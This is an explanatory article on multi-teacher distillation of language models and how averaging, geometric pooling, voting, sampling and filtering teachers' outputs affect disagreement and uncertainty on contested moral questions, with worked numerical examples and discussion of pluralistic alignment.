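# Whether distillation from many teacher models preserves or collapses uncertainty about values

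## Distillation, teacher ensembles and uncertainty about values

Distillation is a machine-learning method that trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more other models, the teachers. It began as a way to compress large systems into small ones that are cheaper to run, and developers now also use it to combine several language models into one. If teachers disagree about an arithmetic question, at least one of them is wrong, and a student that settles on a single confident answer may well be an improvement. Disagreement on moral and political questions does not so clearly mean that a teacher is wrong. Teachers may differ over euthanasia, immigration or eating meat, and a student that learns from all of them might keep the disagreement, keep only an average of their views, or become confident in one answer. Collapse means that the student's spread of answers is markedly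 narrower than that of its teachers combined.

No experiment appears to have distilled several different language models on contested questions and then measured whether the student preserved their disagreement. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns quantities that only resemble uncertainty about values.

### Three forms of distillation

The classic form copies probabilities. A classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on these "soft targets" as well as on the correct labels. Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good teacher gives only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times larger than the one for "carrot", and the ratio carries information about how the teacher generalises. To make such small numbers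 count, they divide the teacher's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher $T$ flattens the distribution. The student trains at the same high temperature and afterwards runs at $T = 1$. Soft targets can teach the student about classes missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images, and after they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. If a teacher puts 0.7 on "wrong" and 0.3 on "not wrong" for a contested question, soft targets give the student both probabilities, whereas a hard label gives it only "wrong".

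Another form of distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) ran a translation model over the training sentences, kept one high-probability translation of each, and trained the student on the results as if they were ordinary data. This method doesn't need the teacher's internal probabilities, so it is practical when the teacher belongs to another company. However, it replaces a whole distribution with one text. For German to English, the single translation found by a simple search held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Much of the remainder is presumably other wordings of the same sentence, so little is lost in translation tasks. For a moral question, the remainder may include the opposite verdict. A developer can avoid this loss by sampling many responses to each question, since sampled texts give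 an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, as *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out.

When a student model trained on other models' text makes a mistake, it ends up in a position its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response and the teacher score each token. Thinking Machines compares learning from teacher-written text to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, found that on-policy distillation beat training on fixed text in school mathematics, even when the teacher and student were the same size.

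The score is commonly the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution $\pi_\theta$ lies from the teacher's $\pi_T$, averaged over what the student itself writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_T(y)\right]$$

Classic probability matching minimises the forward version, which averages over the teacher's outputs instead. Both versions are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the direction matters only when it doesn't. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimising forward divergence stretches the student across both peaks, while minimising reverse divergence settles it near one. Neither formula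 forces this compromise on a student that can form both peaks. However, many on-policy methods score only the tokens that the student samples. Song and Zheng explain that an answer the student almost never writes then receives little direct correction. A minority view that has dropped out may therefore not come back.

### Why developers use several teachers

The oldest reason for distilling from several teachers is accuracy. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting values, averaged their predictions and distilled the average into a single student model. The ensemble (a set of models whose outputs on the same question are considered together) classified 61.1% of audio frames correctly, against 58.9% for a single model, and the student reached 60.8%. Each frame had a correct answer, and the differences among the ten models were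 accidents of training that averaging was meant to remove. It is much less clear that differences over euthanasia are accidents of this sort.

More recent systems use several teachers to combine specialists. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that learns from a different teacher for each domain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports distilling more than ten such experts into one student by minimising a weighted sum of reverse divergences. The aim was to keep each expert's skill while avoiding the drop in performance that often follows from averaging the models' parameters or training on all the tasks at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with twelve specialists that routes each prompt to exactly one. No two teachers score the same response, so the training signal does not represent any moral disagreement between them.

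Developers also use text from whatever strong models are available. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, names models from two other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, as the main generators of the family's fine-tuning data.

These reasons have little to do with values. An aggregation rule, which combines several teachers' outputs into one training signal, may work very well for accuracy or coverage and still settle moral disagreements in a way nobody chose.

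### What "value uncertainty" can mean

Value uncertainty is the lack of a settled answer to a contested normative question. For a language model the phrase covers three different things, and an everyday question is enough to pull them apart: is it wrong to tell a friend that you love a present you dislike? (The numbers that follow are invented.)

Suppose someone asks one model a hundred times whether an act is wrong, and it answers "Yes, that is wrong" fifty times and "No, that is fine" fifty times. Its answer distribution, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, is as spread out as it can be, yet no single reply expresses uncertainty. If four other models split in the same way, all five have the same distribution, so they don't disagree with each other.

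If three of five models always answer "fine" and the other two always answer "wrong", no single model is uncertain. The uncertainty appears only when their answers are pooled, which gives a 60 to 40 split. Teacher disagreement is the part of an ensemble's total uncertainty that comes from such differences between its members.

In a final hypothetical case, all five write a thoughtful paragraph saying that some people prize honesty and others tact, and conclude that it depends on the friendship. When asked for one word, each answers "fine" 99 times in 100. The paragraphs are hedging, which is wording that signals doubt or declines to take a side, but each model's answers barely vary and the models don't disagree with each other.

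A student model can therefore keep one of these and lose the others. If it learns from the teachers that split three to two, and gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, it has kept the pooled spread, but each user sees only one confident answer. If it writes "opinions differ" every time, it may have learnt only to repeat the phrase.

Such gaps occur in existing models. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe models that can correctly state a coin's bias from the prompt, such as a 0.7 chance of heads, but do not sample "heads" and "tails" with matching probabilities. Thinking Machines warns that students trained on teacher-written text can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026)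 measures "faithful calibration", the match between how decisive a response sounds and how confident the model is internally, with 0.5 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. A high score means that the model's hedging reflects its internal confidence, but not necessarily that this confidence is justified.

The choice of measurement matters for the same reason. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that first-token probabilities, the frequencies of sampled answers and the percentages a model reports about itself are different quantities and that researchers should not substitute one for another.

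### Calibration, with and without an answer key

Calibration is the standard test of whether a model's confidence is appropriate on factual questions. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure how far a model falls short of this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, then average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size.

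Models do not do especially well on calibration tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated, so accuracy is no substitute for measuring calibration. Both studies could count right answers, which may not be possible for questions about values.

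Calibration is measured by comparing a model's confidence with how often its answers are correct, but a contested question has no agreed correct answer. Researchers usually treat the majority's answer as correct, and Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show why this fails in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. Suppose a classifier reproduces the human split on every item exactly, so that where 60 people in 100 choose A, it gives A a probability of 0.6. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree, and it is therefore rated badly underconfident. It could score well only by overstating how much people agree. On a dataset in which 100 people had judged how pairs of sentences relate, this ideal classifier had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model.

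Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's distribution with the human one item by item. One of their measures is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. A standard correction that rescales a model's confidence cut the ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced the average distance from human judgement only from 0.26 to 0.22. A model can therefore have a low calibration error and still differ substantially from the distribution of human judgements. The test used sentence pairs rather than moral questions, but the same can happen with any question on which people disagree.

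In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated educational assessment, Claude Haiku's calibration error was 0.051 on decisions where the trained annotators were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. Some of the apparent miscalibration on the split decisions may be appropriate doubt about cases that divided the annotators too.

### Three references, and what "preserved" means under each

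Hu and colleagues reduce the matter to which distribution the model produces and which distribution it should match. For contested questions, there are at least three candidates for the target distribution.

The most readily available baseline is the teachers' combined distribution. If three teachers answer "fine" and two answer "wrong", a student that assigns those answers probabilities of 60% and 40% has preserved the teachers' uncertainty, and one that assigns 99% and 1% has collapsed it. This is the cleanest test of distillation itself because it isolates the effect of the training step. However, it doesn't show that the teachers' split is worth preserving. Five models trained on much the same text are hardly independent, and a 60 to 40 split among them may reflect little more than which five the developer picked.

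Preserving the distribution of human opinion is harder because it also depends on the teachers. If the public is evenly divided over white lies but every teacher answers "fine" 99 times in 100, a student can copy its teachers perfectly and still misrepresent the public, because the disagreement was lost before distillation began. Researchers also have to specify which public they mean. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, which choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that attributes each group's view to the other matches the total exactly but is wrong about both groups. They also show how a small overall error can hide the loss of a minority view. If people answer in proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a model gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model has omitted the view of one person in ten.

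The remaining candidate, from philosophy, is a reasoned credence across moral views, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss at length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A person may be unsure which ethical theory is right, just as they may be unsure of a scientific hypothesis, and can hold degrees of belief in several theories. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes this formally with a set of theories, a credence for each (summing to 1), each theory's evaluation of the available actions, and a "metanormative" theory that combines these into a ranking of actions.

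The choice of that last component can reverse the verdict. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in a lenient view that values a white lie at 1, and credence 0.4 in a strict view that values it at −10, while both views value telling the truth at 0. They should lie if they follow the more probable view, but tell the truth if they maximise expected value, because the lie's expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4. This calculation assumes that the two views measure value on a common scale, which philosophers dispute. *MET* (2026), a paper on moral reasoning in language models, lists both policies among the ways of handling moral uncertainty, along with choosing the option with the least harmful worst case and comparing several frameworks without reducing them to one number.

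A teacher's verdicts are therefore a poor record of its credences. A teacher could split its credence 60 to 40 between two views, apply one of these rules and give the same answer every time. A student trained only on those answers would not learn that the teacher was uncertain. A poll is not a substitute for credence either, because someone can coherently know that most people accept a view and still think it probably false. Under this reference, "preserved" means that the student gives competing moral views the weight that good reasons support, so a student that departs from an arbitrary split among its teachers might be improving on them. This standard is the most attractive in principle but the hardest to use in an experiment, because there is no agreed way to compute the right weights.

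### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, addresses the same problem in terms of how models behave. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable views within one response. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.
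- **Steerable pluralism** means that the model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request, such as that of a philosophical school or a social group.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the proportions in which a reference population gives them.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a city that is considering more car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic response presents the cases for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A steerable model that is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility follows that priority coherently. A distributional model chooses the three options in, say, 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers, because those are the shares of residents who choose them.

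Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers are calibrated to human opinion. Overton pluralism concerns what a response contains, so a model could achieve it even if its one-word answers never varied. Neither captures steerability. A steerable student might give one default answer but still be able to argue each teacher's position when asked. A test of default answers alone would then show a collapse, even though the student could still express the teachers' disagreement.

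### Whether disagreement ought to survive

Sorensen and colleagues argue for preserving differences in people's values. Training a model towards the average human preference treats variation between people as noise, when it is often information about what they value. Exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, its unfairness multiplies. Many societies also regard the acceptance of competing values as a value in itself.

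They also acknowledge that a model that presents every view may create a false balance between a well-supported position and a weak one, and that a model that answers in proportion to public opinion will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. In a society that accepted slavery, a model perfectly calibrated to public opinion would have defended it most of the time. Wu and Bodhwani note that a concentrated distribution is correct where people largely agree, so a student model's narrow distribution doesn't prove that something went wrong. They add that high entropy (a wide spread of probability) may reflect either real disagreement or uncertainty that doesn't correspond to any human view.

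The dispute is mainly about which disagreements among teachers the student should preserve. If one teacher in five answers that vaccines cause autism, that answer is wrong, and a student that drops it has improved. If the teachers divide over whether a competent adult may choose to die, the minority answer may reflect something that the majority missed. Many questions fall between these cases, and people disagree about whether disagreement on them is reasonable. Standard distillation objectives can't distinguish these cases, because they operate on probabilities and treat a probability of 0.2 on an error the same as a probability of 0.2 on a defensible minority view.

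## What averaging, voting and sampling do to disagreement

A developer who trains one student on several teachers must combine their outputs into a single training signal. For the common aggregation rules, simple algebra gives the distribution that an ideal student would learn, meaning a student with unlimited data and enough capacity to reach the lowest possible loss. Real students don't learn exactly this distribution, but we can use it to distinguish what is lost through the aggregation rule from what is lost through imperfect training.

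Suppose two hypothetical panels of ten teachers judge whether the same act is permissible. In the split panel, six teachers give "permissible" a probability of 0.95 and four give it 0.05. In the undecided panel, all ten give it 0.59, which is also the split panel's average.

### Doubt within teachers and disagreement between them

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution $p$ over answers $y$, it is $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, in bits. On a yes-or-no question it runs from 0, when one answer is certain, to 1, when both are equally likely. The entropy of the average of $K$ teachers splits exactly into two parts:

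$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k$$

The left side is the ensemble's total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy measures how undecided the teachers are individually, and the average divergence from the group's mean measures how much they disagree. The identity follows from expanding each divergence as $-H(p_k) - \sum_y p_k(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)$ and averaging over the teachers, which turns the second term into $H(\bar p)$. Statisticians call the disagreement term mutual information because it is also the average amount you would learn about the answer from finding out which teacher gave it.

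The split panel has a total entropy of 0.98 bits. Each teacher's own entropy is 0.29 bits, so the other 0.69 bits are disagreement. The undecided panel also has a total entropy of 0.98 bits, but all of it is the teachers' own entropy and none is disagreement.

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, call the disagreement term "knowledge uncertainty" and the average entropy "data uncertainty". Those names suit their setting, in which the models are plausible fits to the same data and should diverge only where the data give little guidance. Teachers from different companies may diverge because their developers wanted different behaviour. The identity still holds for these teachers because it is arithmetic, but a large disagreement term no longer shows a lack of knowledge.

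### Averaging keeps the total and loses the split

Classic distillation minimises forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. With several teachers, the usual loss averages the divergences from each teacher to the student $\pi$. Adding and subtracting $\log \bar p$ inside that loss gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, \pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \pi) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p)$$

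Only the first term on the right depends on the student, and it is zero exactly when $\pi = \bar p$. The ideal student therefore learns the teachers' arithmetic mean. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for whole responses and for teachers with unequal weights.

The leftover term is again the teachers' disagreement. Training on the split panel can never push the loss below 0.69 bits, while training on the undecided panel can push it to zero. A developer could therefore infer the disagreement from the training loss, but not from the student's answer distribution, because both panels produce a student that gives "permissible" a probability of 0.59. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) write in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* that "multiple distributions can collapse to the same mean." They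 and Malinin and colleagues respond with students that output a distribution over distributions.

The student keeps all 0.98 bits of uncertainty, so its answer distribution hasn't collapsed in the sense of narrowing. But it loses the reason for that uncertainty, which could be ten hesitant advisers or two confident camps. The two cases call for different responses from a user, because with two camps it makes sense to hear each side's case.

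### Multiplying, and the power of a veto

Reverse divergence, the usual choice in on-policy distillation, leads to a different average. The summed loss rearranges in much the same way:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_k) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, g) - \log Z, \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k p_k(y)^{1/K}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes $g$ sum to 1. The minimum is at $\pi = g$, the teachers' normalised geometric mean. With two possible answers, this means averaging the teachers' log odds. In the split panel, six teachers have odds of 19 to 1 in favour of "permissible" and four have odds of 1 to 19, so the pooled odds are $19^{0.6-0.4} = 19^{0.2} \approx 1.8$, a probability of 0.64.

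That is only slightly further from an even split than 0.59, and if the panel were split five to five, both means would be 0.5. The student will keep much of the spread on a question like this one unless limited capacity forces it onto one peak.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean matters more when there is a third answer. Suppose one teacher gives "permissible" 0.70, "wrong" 0.01 and "it depends" 0.29, and a second teacher gives the same figures with the two verdicts swapped. The arithmetic mean gives each verdict 0.355 and leaves "it depends" at 0.29. The geometric mean gives each verdict 0.18 and raises "it depends" to 0.63. A student trained on the geometric mean would mostly hedge, although both teachers mostly take a side, because each teacher nearly rules out the other's preferred verdict. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun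 and colleagues, 2026) describes the arithmetic mean as a logical "OR" and the geometric mean as a logical "AND" that favours regions of consensus.

Some designers want this effect. *DemoPSD* (2026), a method that blends a student's distribution with that of a better-informed teacher, uses the geometric mean partly because arithmetic mixing can produce "a diffuse target with inflated entropy". Avoiding the extra entropy is sensible when the two distributions are competing guesses at the next step of a calculation, but it represents the disagreement itself when they are competing moral verdicts.

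The geometric mean also gives less influence to teachers whose probabilities are close to even. If five teachers give "permissible" a probability of 0.95 and five give it 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.73 and the geometric mean is 0.81. Di and colleagues present a version of this as a strength. They combine an expert, which has 90% of the weight, with teachers that spread their probability evenly over ten responses because they lack knowledge of the subject. When the expert's probability for the correct response is above about 0.76, the geometric mean retains more of the expert's confidence than the arithmetic mean does. They suggest this may help explain why on-policy distillation causes less forgetting of earlier skills. However, an even split on euthanasia may reflect a considered position rather than ignorance, and the formula treats both the same way.

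An extreme probability has the opposite effect. Suppose nine teachers give "permissible" 0.6 and the tenth gives it 0.001. The arithmetic mean falls only to 0.54, but the geometric mean falls to 0.42, so one teacher in ten has reversed the verdict. Any probability below about 0.025 would do the same, and a probability of exactly zero would eliminate the answer, whatever the other nine teachers gave it. Di and colleagues prove that under arithmetic pooling, an answer always keeps at least the probability a teacher gives it multiplied by that teacher's weight. Under geometric pooling, a teacher with a small weight can push the answer's probability arbitrarily close to zero.

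| Panel | Total entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.95, four at 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Ten at 0.59 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Nine at 0.6, one at 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1 |

The veto matters for values because tiny probabilities often result from safety training. A teacher trained never to endorse some act may give the endorsement a probability of one in a million, which would outweigh mild approval from the other nine teachers. Whether that is a flaw depends on the question, since many people would want a veto over instructions for making a weapon, but far fewer would want one over white lies.

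Developers can adopt the geometric mean without intending to. Razafindralambo and colleagues note that averaging the teachers' raw scores before converting them into probabilities produces it. Minimizing a weighted sum of reverse divergences at each token also produces it. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to merge specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following.

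The terminology can also mislead. *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* (2026) proves that the traditional multi-teacher loss is equivalent to logarithmic, or geometric, pooling. The theorem is about pooling beliefs over the student's parameters, so it doesn't contradict the result for forward divergence. Each teacher's outputs define a distribution over parameter settings, and multiplying those distributions is the same as adding the teachers' losses. If the losses are forward divergences, the student's answers still approach the arithmetic mean.

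### Voting

A majority vote discards the most information about disagreement. It labels all three panels in the table "permissible", which gives the student a target of 1 for each. A unanimous panel and a panel split six to four therefore become identical training examples. Improving the student can't recover the disagreement, because the vote removes it before training starts.

Training on vote shares loses less information, but it still discards each teacher's own uncertainty and keeps only the disagreement between teachers. If each teacher casts one vote for its preferred answer, the split panel yields a target of 0.6, close to its mean of 0.59. The undecided panel yields a target of 1, because all ten teachers slightly prefer the same answer.

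### One teacher's answer per prompt

When a student trains on text that its teachers wrote, the developer can pick one teacher at random for each prompt. If that teacher's answer is a fair sample from its distribution, each training example is also a fair sample from $\bar p$. The expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \bar p}\left[-\log \pi(y)\right] = H(\bar p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \pi)$$

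and its minimum is again the arithmetic mean. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) states the version for a single teacher: training on sampled text has the same loss as forward divergence, plus an entropy term that the student can't affect. A student can therefore learn a 59 to 41 split even though no single training example expresses any doubt.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) criticizes arithmetic pooling for resembling a random dictatorship, in which chance decides whose view prevails each time. If each member's welfare is the expected log-probability that it gives to the group's outputs, no arithmetic pool can make one member better off without making another worse off. A geometric pool can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. This criticism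 assumes that the members should merge into one coherent agent. If the goal is to represent a lasting disagreement, choosing one member's view at random each time may be better than a compromise that no member proposed.

The guarantee for sampled text holds in expectation, but several common features of training undermine it. The simplest is having too few samples. If the student sees ten answers to a question, each from a randomly chosen member of the split panel, there is an 18% chance that most of them say "wrong". Taking exactly one answer from each teacher cuts the standard deviation of the "permissible" share from 0.16 to 0.07, because the number of answers from each camp no longer varies by chance.

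Di and colleagues prove that a student that only counts the teachers' tokens approaches the arithmetic mean, and that its average error shrinks roughly as $\log T / T$ over $T$ rounds of training. But their bound also grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the number of possible responses, which is enormous for ordinary text. A real student has to generalise from similar questions, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it does that.

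Repeated training on the same examples is a subtler problem. If a dataset contains a thousand similar prompts, each with one answer sampled from the split panel, about 590 answers will say "permissible" and 410 "wrong". A large student that goes over this data many times can memorise the answers and become nearly certain about every prompt. Its answers would still split 59 to 41 overall, so an evaluation that looked only at totals would not detect the loss of uncertainty on individual questions.

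Nemani and colleagues guard against such overfitting by checking the student's log-loss on correct labels after each pass and stopping when it hasn't improved for five passes. Contested questions have no correct labels, but a developer could hold back some of the teachers' answers and check the student against those.

Limited capacity can make a student settle on one answer, but it can also create uncertainty that the teachers don't have. If every teacher calls one act permissible and another wrong, a student that can't tell the acts apart will give each verdict half the probability. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* makes the related point that when teachers are derived from the student's own model, the student can match any one of them perfectly in that teacher's domain but may be unable to match all of them at once.

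Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens the distribution the student has learnt. A student that has learnt a probability of exactly 0.59 for "permissible" will give that answer 86% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 97% of the time at 0.1, and every time if it always picks the most likely answer. A user would see a collapse that training did not cause, and sampling at a temperature of 1 would undo it.

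Sampling the teachers at low temperature permanently removes each teacher's own uncertainty from the training data, but keeps the disagreement between teachers. If every teacher gives its most likely answer, the split panel gives six answers to four, so the student learns a probability of 0.6 for the majority answer. The undecided panel gives ten identical answers, so the student learns to be certain of that answer.

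Developers also filter the text they collect. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* shows that keeping only successful responses replaces the teacher's distribution with its distribution conditional on success. That is the purpose of the filter in mathematics, but for moral questions "success" usually means that a judge liked the response. If a filter passes 90% of the split panel's "permissible" answers and 60% of its "wrong" answers, the student's target probability for "permissible" rises from 0.59 to 0.68, even though no teacher's view has changed.

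### Mixing tokens and mixing whole answers

So far each answer has been a single word. Language models write longer answers token by token, which gives a developer two ways to average the teachers. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) describes both. The developer can average the teachers' probabilities for complete answers, or average their next-token probabilities at each position and multiply the results. Only the first method assumes that one teacher wrote the whole answer.

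Training on sampled answers mixes whole answers. Di and colleagues show that each teacher's effective weight therefore changes after every word, according to how likely that teacher was to have written the text so far. In the split panel, the four strict teachers start with 40% of the weight. After the opening "Wrong", their share rises to 93% because they wrote nearly all the answers that begin this way, so the reasons that follow will mostly be theirs too.

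Under token mixing with fixed weights, the four teachers keep only 40% of the weight even after an answer opens with their verdict, so the six permissive teachers supply most of the explanation for a verdict they reject. Suppose a teacher made to continue from a verdict it disfavours retracts that verdict 80% of the time. Each of the ten teachers writing alone would contradict its opening in 4% of answers, as would a mixture of whole answers. Under token mixing, 39% of answers would reverse themselves halfway. The final verdicts in this symmetrical example would still split about 60 to 40, so counting them would not reveal the reversals.

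Whole answers can also preserve evidence that the teachers had formed camps, which a single verdict cannot. If a response covers two similar questions, the same teacher answers both. If its leaning carries over from one to the other, the two verdicts will match in 90% of the split panel's responses but in only 52% of the undecided panel's. A student trained on such responses could reproduce this difference, and an observer could then detect the camps from its output. If the questions are separate prompts, this information is lost, because a different teacher may answer each one.

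Under the geometric pooling objective that Di and colleagues analyse, the probability of an answer's opening depends on everything that might follow it, and is higher if the teachers continue it in similar ways. In their example, an expert with 90% of the weight starts with the correct token 99% of the time, while a second teacher chooses every token at random. After a correct start the expert's text is almost fixed, and after a wrong start it is as random as the second teacher's. The pooled probability of a correct start is 0.98 for one-token answers but 0.85 for forty-token answers, and for long enough answers a wrong start becomes more likely than a correct one. The arithmetic mean gives a correct start a probability of 0.94 at every length. On a moral question, a verdict that the teachers all defend in the same stock phrases would gain probability over one that they defend with a variety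 of arguments.

Wording also affects measured disagreement. Two teachers that reach the same verdict in different words have different distributions over texts, so the mutual information between them is positive. Malinin and Gales estimate the entropy terms for whole sequences from samples, because there are too many possible sequences to list. To measure disagreement about values, a researcher would first have to sort the sampled texts by verdict, because otherwise much of the measured disagreement might be about style.

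### Underconfident averages, and what that means without an answer key

A well-known statistical result seems to count against averaging probabilities. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and "lacks sharpness", meaning it is too spread out.

Suppose, for example, that two fair coins decide whether an event happens. It is certain after two heads, impossible after two tails, and has a 50% chance if the coins differ. Two forecasters each see a different coin and give the event a 75% chance if theirs is heads and 25% if it is tails. Both are perfectly calibrated. But their average is only 75% when both coins are heads and the event is certain, and still 25% when both are tails and it is impossible. Averaging their probabilities fails to combine the evidence that each forecaster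 has and the other lacks.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) reports that an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident in proportion to their expected disagreement. If the forecasters are overconfident, averaging may instead improve calibration, because the added spread offsets the excess confidence, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports. Language models are often overconfident on factual questions, so averaging several of them could well help there.

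Statisticians also have remedies for underconfidence. Ranjan and Gneiting recalibrate the average with a further transformation. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes discarding the forecasts with the lowest and highest means before averaging the rest.

Everything here depends on outcomes, which moral questions lack. What the theorem implies for values therefore depends on the reference that takes their place:

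- If the reference is the teachers' combined distribution, the arithmetic mean matches it by definition and cannot be underconfident.
- If the reference is public opinion, the mean is right when each teacher faithfully speaks for one group and the weights equal the groups' shares of the population. Sharpening it would then take probability away from minorities.
- If the reference is a reasoned credence, the theorem may apply in spirit. Teachers with independent moral insight that all lean the same way would justify more confidence together than any of them has alone. But models trained on overlapping text have seen much the same coin, and nobody has outcomes from which to estimate how far to sharpen.

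If a developer tuned a sharpening step on factual questions and then applied it to moral ones, it would narrow the student's views with no evidence that they were too broad. Trimming would be worse because it removes outlying forecasts, which on a contested question may be the minority's view.

One theorem in favour of pooling does apply to questions without a correct answer, because it holds for every possible answer. Razafindralambo and colleagues consider a family of averages that runs from the minimum of the teachers' probabilities to the maximum, with the geometric and arithmetic means in between. For any average from the geometric to the arithmetic mean, the log-probability of each answer is at least as high as the average of the log-probabilities that the individual teachers give it. They construct counterexamples for averages outside that range. In a survey, either mean would therefore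 predict a random respondent's opinion at least as well, by log score, as the teachers do on average. The guarantee is modest, and because both means satisfy it, it doesn't help a developer choose between them.

### Axioms for combining teachers

Another way to choose a pooling rule is to state what a good rule must do and see which rules qualify. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews axioms that single out arithmetic, geometric and purely multiplicative pooling, and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) also assesses such rules against practical and epistemic goals. A natural requirement is that the pooled probability of an answer should depend only on the probabilities that the individuals give to that answer. The arithmetic mean meets this requirement, but the geometric mean does not, as when "it depends" rose from 0.29 to 0.63. The geometric mean has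 the advantage that if everyone receives the same new evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. No choice between these properties is neutral, but the axioms show which properties each rule lacks.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, propose five axioms for combining teachers' outputs. The combined output must be a valid probability distribution, and it must give some probability to any answer to which every teacher gives some. Teachers with more weight must have more influence, small changes in the inputs must cause small changes in the output, and temperature must act consistently. They acknowledge that many rules satisfy these axioms, including the arithmetic and geometric means. None of the axioms mentions disagreement, so a rule could satisfy all five and still treat the split and undecided panels identically.

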